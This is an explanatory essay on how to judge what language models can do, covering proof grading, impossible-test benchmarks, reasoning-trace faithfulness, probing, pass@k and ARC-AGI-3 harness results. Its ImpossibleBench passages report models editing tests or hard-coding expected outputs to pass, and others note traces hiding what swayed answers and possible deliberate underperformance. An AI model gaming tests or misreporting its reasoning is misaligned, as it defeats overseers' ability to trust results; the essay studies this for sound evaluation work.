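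In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared models' final answers with their working on 200 problems like the one about C. They used language models to check each solution for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, careless rounding and arithmetic mistakes. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but it did so without any of these faults on only 6.0%. For o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%.

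Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 6.0%, but for a different reason. Only 7.0% of its answers were correct, and nearly all of those had sound working. It had a limit of 10,000 tokens, and its score rose when Sheng and colleagues raised the limit. In a separate experiment on 40 of the problems, it scored 43%. o1, however, scored 8.0% with either 5,000 or 40,000 tokens. So Grok 3 mini's 6.0% came mostly from unsound working, and Gemini's came mostly from the token limit. This difference is visible only when answers and working are scored separately.

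A written solution can leave out steps that the model worked through. Models such as o1 do much of their reasoning in a hidden trace, and the checkers saw only the solution, so some of the missing steps may have been in the trace.

The low olympiad scores from early 2025 are now out of date. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote earned all 42 a year later. The earlier failures were real, but they weren't evidence of a lasting limit on language models.

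Proofs of research-level problems are harder still to grade, and experts can disagree about them. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten such problems right. The number was uncertain because the graders accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, and some proofs were borderline.

### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

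If a task is impossible, researchers don't have to judge the model's working, because any success must come from a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automatic tests for programming tasks so that the tests conflicted with the instructions. In one version, a test required a wrong output. In the other, two tests contradicted each other. The models were supposed to follow the instructions even if that meant failing a test, so the ideal score was 0%.

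GPT-5 passed 54% of the contradictory tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Models passed by, for example, editing the tests or writing code that recognized a test and returned the expected output. When only one test was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs but 2.9% of a set of short programming problems.

Some of the 76% may have been honest mistakes. If the instructions for a repair are vague, a model might reasonably treat the test as a clearer statement of what the user wants. The 54% is stronger evidence because no legitimate program can pass two contradictory tests.

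The rates also depended heavily on the prompt. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose prompt and 1% when told to stop and report any faulty tests. The change did not significantly affect scores on the original problems. On the contradictory software repairs, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%.

A score of zero on an impossible test is also ambiguous, because the model may have followed the instructions or been unable to find a way around them. More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although newer Claude models passed fewer than an older one.

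Zhong and colleagues also asked language models to look for cheating in the transcripts. These models caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs, so reading the working alone would have missed many shortcuts that the impossible tests exposed.

Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to mathematics. With their BrokenArXiv benchmark, they ask models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any supposed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to recognize whether the model claims to have one and doesn't need to find the mistake.

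GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have a proof in its 168 responses to the August 2026 edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and wrote that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. On a companion set of questions with final answers, it labeled all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. The olympiad models of 2025, by contrast, claimed success almost every time.

Some strong models are less likely to say when they can't prove a statement. Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.0% on October's final-answer questions but only 39.8% on that month's BrokenArXiv, where a model that always said it couldn't prove the statement would have scored 66.7%.

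### Do reasoning traces mention what changed the answer?

A model's answer can depend on something that never appears in its working. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that supported A without mentioning the pattern.

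The explanations alone would have looked like ordinary reasoning mistakes. Turpin and colleagues identified the real influence by comparing the answers with and without the pattern, much as Pfungst compared Hans's answers when the questioner did and didn't know the total.

Models trained to write long reasoning traces also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These rates may be different for newer models.

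These experiments don't show that traces are useless. A model can copy a hint without writing anything down, but it may need the trace to keep track of a long calculation. We have more reason to trust the trace when the model couldn't get the answer without it.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its trace by changing the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then had the model give its answer. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the trace. The answers depended on the traces much more in some tasks than in others.

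Editing a model's trace can also help explain a wrong answer. Suppose the trace for a causal reasoning item contains a misreading of one link between two variables. That mistake may have caused the wrong answer, or the model may have reached that answer for another reason. If correcting the link and letting the model continue usually leads to the right answer, the mistake probably mattered.

### Looking inside the model

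Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the parts of language models that do simple arithmetic. They found a small set of important neurons (the basic units of the network) that follow simple rules rather than a general method such as column addition. For example, a neuron might respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range and make some answers more likely. Many of these rough rules together can pick out the right answer.

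In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total, while another determined that the last digit was 5. When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

Whether a collection of simple rules counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If the rules work for every pair of two-digit numbers, the model can add two-digit numbers. The same rules would be a shortcut on a test of adding numbers of any length, and we would expect the model to fail once the numbers became too long for the rules.

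A model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, can also suggest that it had information it didn't use. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from them. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, from 2024, Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They then had the model answer each question many times and used the probe to choose among the answers. For some questions, this method selected the correct answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

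Even if a probe can recover the correct answer from a model's activations, the model may not have computed that answer, because the probe can do the computation itself. Suppose a question asks whether a is larger than b, and the activations contain both numbers. A probe that calculates a − b and checks whether the result is positive will always be right, even if the model never compares the two.

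A model may work something out and not use the result. In *Amnesic Probing*, a 2021 study of BERT, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. The information that probes could read most accurately wasn't necessarily what mattered most to the predictions.

Changing the activations is therefore a better test than reading them. If a probe finds correct answers that a model doesn't give, researchers can try to strengthen the signal the probe uses and see whether the model's own answers improve. They need to apply the same change to every item, because if the probe's output for each item determines the direction of the change, the probe may be supplying the answers.

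## Could the model have succeeded under other conditions?

Researchers can test whether a model could have answered correctly by strengthening a signal inside it, but they more often change the conditions it works under, such as the wording of the prompt, the time for reasoning, the tools or the number of attempts. If the model then succeeds, whether it could do the task all along depends on what "can" means and on how much the new conditions contributed to the answer.

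### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what people know about their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. An English speaker who has never learned Mandarin can't follow a sentence in it because they lack the knowledge.

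Psychologists use this distinction to compare minds that face different obstacles. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two examples. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But in a puppet show, they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they do seem to know something about gravity. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, this result is stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

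Firestone wants researchers to give machines the same chance. Some image-recognition networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The answer format therefore explains at least part of why the networks' labels seem so strange.

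Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers often question whether a language model's success reflects competence but rarely question whether its failure reflects a lack of competence. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability. The test may demand something besides the ability it is meant to measure, the model may get too little computation before it has to answer, or another process inside the model may interfere.

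The best evidence of interference comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers looked inside the networks and found a general method for adding while memorized answers to the training problems were still lowering the networks' scores on new problems. Those scores improved only after further training removed the memorized answers. Researchers can rarely see a hidden ability this directly in a large language model.

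Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying that a model has an ability because its method isn't a human one. They care about whether the method works on new problems.

### What would count as having an ability?

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, but it is difficult to decide which conditions count as ideal. If any conditions are allowed, a model can pass every test whose answer key fits in the prompt, while allowing only ordinary conditions makes competence hard to distinguish from performance.

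Other researchers emphasize reliability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar items and conditions. By this definition, a single item can't establish whether a model has a capability. A failure, for example, may be due to unclear wording or a mistake in reading the model's answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it with a fixed amount of computation is above a threshold δ, and as out of reach if that chance is practically zero. Tasks that the model solves occasionally belong to neither group.

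Both views can use the same quantity. Let s(B) be a model's success rate under conditions B, which include the prompt, the tools and the time for reasoning:

Competence: s(B) ≥ δ for at least one acceptable B

Reliability: s(B) ≥ δ for most of the B that matter

Most of the disagreement is then about which conditions to allow. Requiring reliable success raises a similar problem to allowing "ideal" conditions, because a tester can choose variations that would make almost anyone fail. For example, a good chemist would fail a chemistry exam written in a language they couldn't read.

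Suppose a model scores 50% on yes/no causal questions with a plain prompt and 90% with a detailed one, much as GPT-4o did on CounterBench with the CoIn prompt. The model can answer these questions on the competence view, as long as the detailed prompt is acceptable, but on the reliability view it can do so only when someone supplies that prompt. Which description is better depends on the purpose. A company whose customers will type plain questions should expect 50%, while a safety evaluator who wants to know what a skilled user could get from the model should plan for 90%.

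When a new prompt raises a model's score, researchers can't easily tell whether it brought out the reasoning or supplied it. One approach is to test parts of the prompt separately. If asking the model to check each causal link works nearly as well as the full prompt, the model could probably already use the method. If the gain disappears without a step-by-step explanation, the prompt probably supplied the method, although the model still had to carry it out. Researchers who try many prompts will also find some that raise the score by luck, so they need to measure the gain on items they didn't use to choose the prompt.

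### Did the model attempt the task?

Philosophers have often analyzed a person's abilities as what they would succeed at if they tried. We can extend this idea to models, without assuming that they have intentions, by saying that a model is attempting a task if the task explains its answers better than anything else does. If it is, its answers should change when a relevant fact changes but not when only the wording changes.

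A question might state how many sisters Alice has and ask how many her brother has. A model that copies the number of Alice's sisters will change its answer when that number changes and keep it when Alice is renamed Emma, so it looks as if it is attempting the task. But if Alice is replaced by a boy named Alan, the correct answer falls by one while the model's answer stays the same. Copying explains this model's answers better than reasoning about the family does, so its errors are weak evidence about whether it could do the reasoning.

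A model may fail a task without attempting it. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused in about 30% of its attempts, usually by entering an apology into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Other models gave up partway through, declaring the task impossible or telling the user what to do next. The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether the first model could have solved the tasks it refused.

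Setting refusals aside makes sense, but researchers should decide in advance what counts as one. Otherwise, a model's defenders could explain away every failure by saying the model hadn't tried. A model might also underperform deliberately, and then conditions that would normally bring out an ability may not reveal it.

### How much could the help have taught?

Some kinds of help only clarify what the tester wants, while others could teach the model the whole task. The table gives the usual interpretation of success and failure with each kind of help.

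| Change | What it might add | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer format | What a valid answer looks like | The old format was probably the obstacle | The format wasn't the main obstacle |
| Worked examples | The test's conventions, or a pattern to copy | It could do the task, or learn it from a few cases | Weak evidence of inability, since other help might work |
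| More reasoning time | No information about the task | It had a method that needed more steps | Stronger evidence, if it used the extra time |
| Tools | Part of the work | The model and the tool can do the task together | It lacks a method or can't use the tool |
| More attempts | More chances to guess | It succeeds occasionally, unless guessing explains it | Its success rate is below some limit |
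| Fine-tuning | The ability itself, or a shortcut | It can learn to pass the test | Strong evidence of inability, if the training works on similar tasks |

### Format

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether extra task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, just as they hurt young children more than older ones. They used 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. In one experiment, they asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, which doesn't require it to understand a question about grammar. In another experiment, they compared having models write an answer with having them choose one from a list.

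Hu and Frank found that models generally did better with less demanding evaluation methods, and that the advantage tended to be larger for smaller models. This difference by model size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. They also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

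Guessing may explain part of the result for analogies. A model guessing at random will sometimes choose the correct option from a list, but it will rarely write the correct answer. The gap in accuracy between choosing and writing would therefore shrink as models improved, even if writing placed no extra demand on them. Guessing can't explain the result for grammar, where it scores 50% with either method, or for word prediction, where Hu and Frank compared probabilities instead of counting correct answers.

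Newer models can also lose points because of the answer format. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard competition problems and asked for solutions either as ordinary text or as JSON, a format with labeled fields that programs can read. The JSON prompt was long, so Fan also tried a prompt that asked for the same details in prose.

| Model | Short prompt, ordinary text | Detailed prompt, ordinary text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
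|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The two weaker models lost some accuracy because of the longer instructions and much more because they had to answer in JSON. Haiku's JSON loss occurred mainly because the output limit cut off many of its answers. GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points when it had four times as many tokens and none of its answers were cut off. When the models reasoned in ordinary text and then converted the result to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini 87%. Evidently, they could solve many of the problems they had failed.

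Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so only models with spare capacity can do both. But Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same with the short prompt, so we can't tell from that score which model has spare capacity. Without a separate measure of spare capacity, the explanation nearly restates the result. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 also fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another competition when it had to use JSON, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133.

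### Examples, reasoning time and tools

Worked examples can correct an unfair comparison between language models and people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

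The examples may have explained the task or taught the models how to do it. A researcher could test which by using examples that show the answer format but come from an unrelated task. If these help just as much, the models probably needed to learn only the format. Copying would not easily explain success on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the examples.

More reasoning time gives a model no information about the task, so success with more time is better evidence that it already had a usable method. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation before it answers. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few repetitions the model favored "jars", and after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is one item with two options, but the model's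 scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with more repetitions.

A model may not reason for longer just because it is allowed to. The UK AI Security Institute set reasoning effort to "high" for every reasoning model in its study, yet two models from one developer used very few reasoning tokens, so their failures don't show what they could do with long reasoning. Before drawing conclusions from a failure, researchers should check how much the model reasoned.

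When a model needs a tool for part of a task, it may be unclear whether that part belongs to the ability being tested. In a letter analogy, a model might be shown that ABC changes to ABD and asked to change MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without running a program.

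A model that succeeds with a program has shown that it can reason by analogy if counting is only an extra demand. But if following an unfamiliar order is part of the ability, the program does part of what the test was meant to measure. Researchers could test whether counting is the obstacle by writing each letter's position next to the letter. A model that still failed would have some difficulty other than counting. Having a model write a program for the Tower of Hanoi involves a similar choice about what to measure.

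### More attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The UK AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at every task. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The correct answer in these tasks is a hidden piece of text that would be very hard to guess, so one success is usually good evidence that the model can solve the task. The table shows how often a model that only guesses would succeed at least once on tasks with other kinds of answers.

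| Type of answer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Four options | 25% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

A pass@10 of 99.9% on a yes/no test is no evidence of ability, because random guessing would achieve the same score. Even three-digit answers become easy to guess if a model has enough attempts.

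Repeated failure gives an upper limit on the success rate. If a model fails n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0. The limit is about 3% for the 100 failed attempts in Anthropic's rule about broken tasks, and about 0.3% for 1,000. After ten failures the limit is 26%, so a model that fails a task ten times in a row might still solve it a quarter of the time.

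The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. We can learn little from a hundred attempts with a misleading prompt about how the model would do with a better one. A low success rate can also matter in practice. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. That is very useful to someone who can check the results automatically, as a programmer or a hacker often can, but much less useful to someone who can't tell which attempt worked.

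### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning rewards a language model's successful attempts, and in mathematics the reward usually depends only on the final answer. In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to compare trained models with the base models they came from, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts, often hundreds.

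An example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96.2% |
| Trained | 99% | 0% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

Training made this model much more reliable on problem A but took away its rare successes on problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers were then using it, mostly made models more likely to find solutions that the base model could already produce.

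Wen, Liu and colleagues replied later that year that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Much of the argument concerned the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They proposed counting an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model they tested on the AIME outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

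The reply weakens the original argument but does not fully answer it. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' rare correct solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. They had also seen the same crossover in programming, where automatic tests make a lucky success much less likely. Wen and colleagues relied on a language model to judge the reasoning, and such judges sometimes accept flawed reasoning or reject sound reasoning.

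The two sides may also disagree less than it seems, because making existing skills more reliable can turn an almost impossible task into a feasible one. Suppose a solution has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the whole solution 0.08% of the time, or about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 97%, the model will complete the solution 54% of the time. Since no single step is new to the model, the base model could arguably already do the task on the competence view, while on the reliability view training gave it the ability.

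### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on questions with known answers makes it even harder to tell whether a model already had an ability or learned it in training. It can also teach a shortcut, which probably explains part of the gains from training on CLADDER. If a few dozen examples are enough, and the improvement carries over to different kinds of item, the model probably had most of the ability already. A model that needs thousands of examples and improves only on similar items has probably learned something new and narrow.

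Firestone discusses image networks that classified by texture instead of shape, labeling a cat with elephant skin an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the answer, the networks used shape. Firestone takes this to mean that the networks could have used shape all along, but their training had never required it. This is a fair conclusion about what networks of this kind can learn, but it doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary pictures could already classify by shape, because the new training may have created that ability.

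Failure after training is stronger evidence of inability. Firestone's main example is a study of nine image networks that learned to judge whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Limited visual acuity couldn't explain this failure, and neither could the answer format, since people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concluded that the networks probably differed from people in a deep way.

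But the conclusion held only for the networks in that study. In 2021, Funke, Borowski and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger network of the same general type, pretrained on many photographs, and it distinguished same from different with high accuracy. Failure after training can show that a particular model couldn't learn a task from particular data, but it is much weaker evidence about what a larger or better prepared model could do.

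### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles show how hard it can be to separate a model's contribution from that of its software. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes at each level with the number people needed, so a model can solve a puzzle and still lose points for taking extra actions.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public puzzles under the official conditions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 95.35% for the same model with software called Schema. Schema has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Part of the 95.35% came from replays. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, it played again at a higher reasoning setting, and the team kept the better result.

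Software can help a model without containing a strategy for the puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. ARC Prize's provider adapter, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, gives a model the same kind of help.

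The latest figures are from the December 2026 competition results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. The winning program in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% and can run without an internet connection.

The gap may arise because the standard software prevents the model from showing an ability it has. The adapter contains nothing about the games, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with it even when reasoning effort was set to "none". ARC Prize also found that, on games Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. We would expect this if the standard software had been making the model work out the same things repeatedly.

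The standard scores are another hint that lost memory was the problem. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. The standard software discards hidden reasoning between requests, so a model that reasons privately may lose conclusions it would otherwise have put in its notes. ARC Prize doesn't give this explanation, and it would need its own test.

The other reading attributes the score to the software, as in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). On this view, deciding what to remember is part of the ability the benchmark measures, and the adapter does some of this for the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the benchmark as saturated at 99.9%, which is the score with the adapter.

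However, software alone can't explain the 99.9%, because the same kind of help only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Tripling would raise Sol's 7.78% on the semi-private puzzles, the set used for Astra's scores, to about 23%, and its 13.33% on the public puzzles to about 40%. Most of the remaining difference must come from the model.

The case for crediting the software is stronger for Schema, because its designers supplied the strategy of writing and testing a program and could study the public games while they built it. But GPT-6 Astra seems to need less of this guidance. When ARC Prize tested it with software that let it run its own code, the model built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrol movements. Because the people ARC Prize tested could not run code, it treats these results as the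 joint performance of the model and its tools.

GPT-6 Astra can evidently work out the rules of unfamiliar games and play them efficiently. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It is much less reliable when it has to keep everything it needs in its own notes, and 62.7% is a fair measure of how well it learns and plays the games while keeping those notes.
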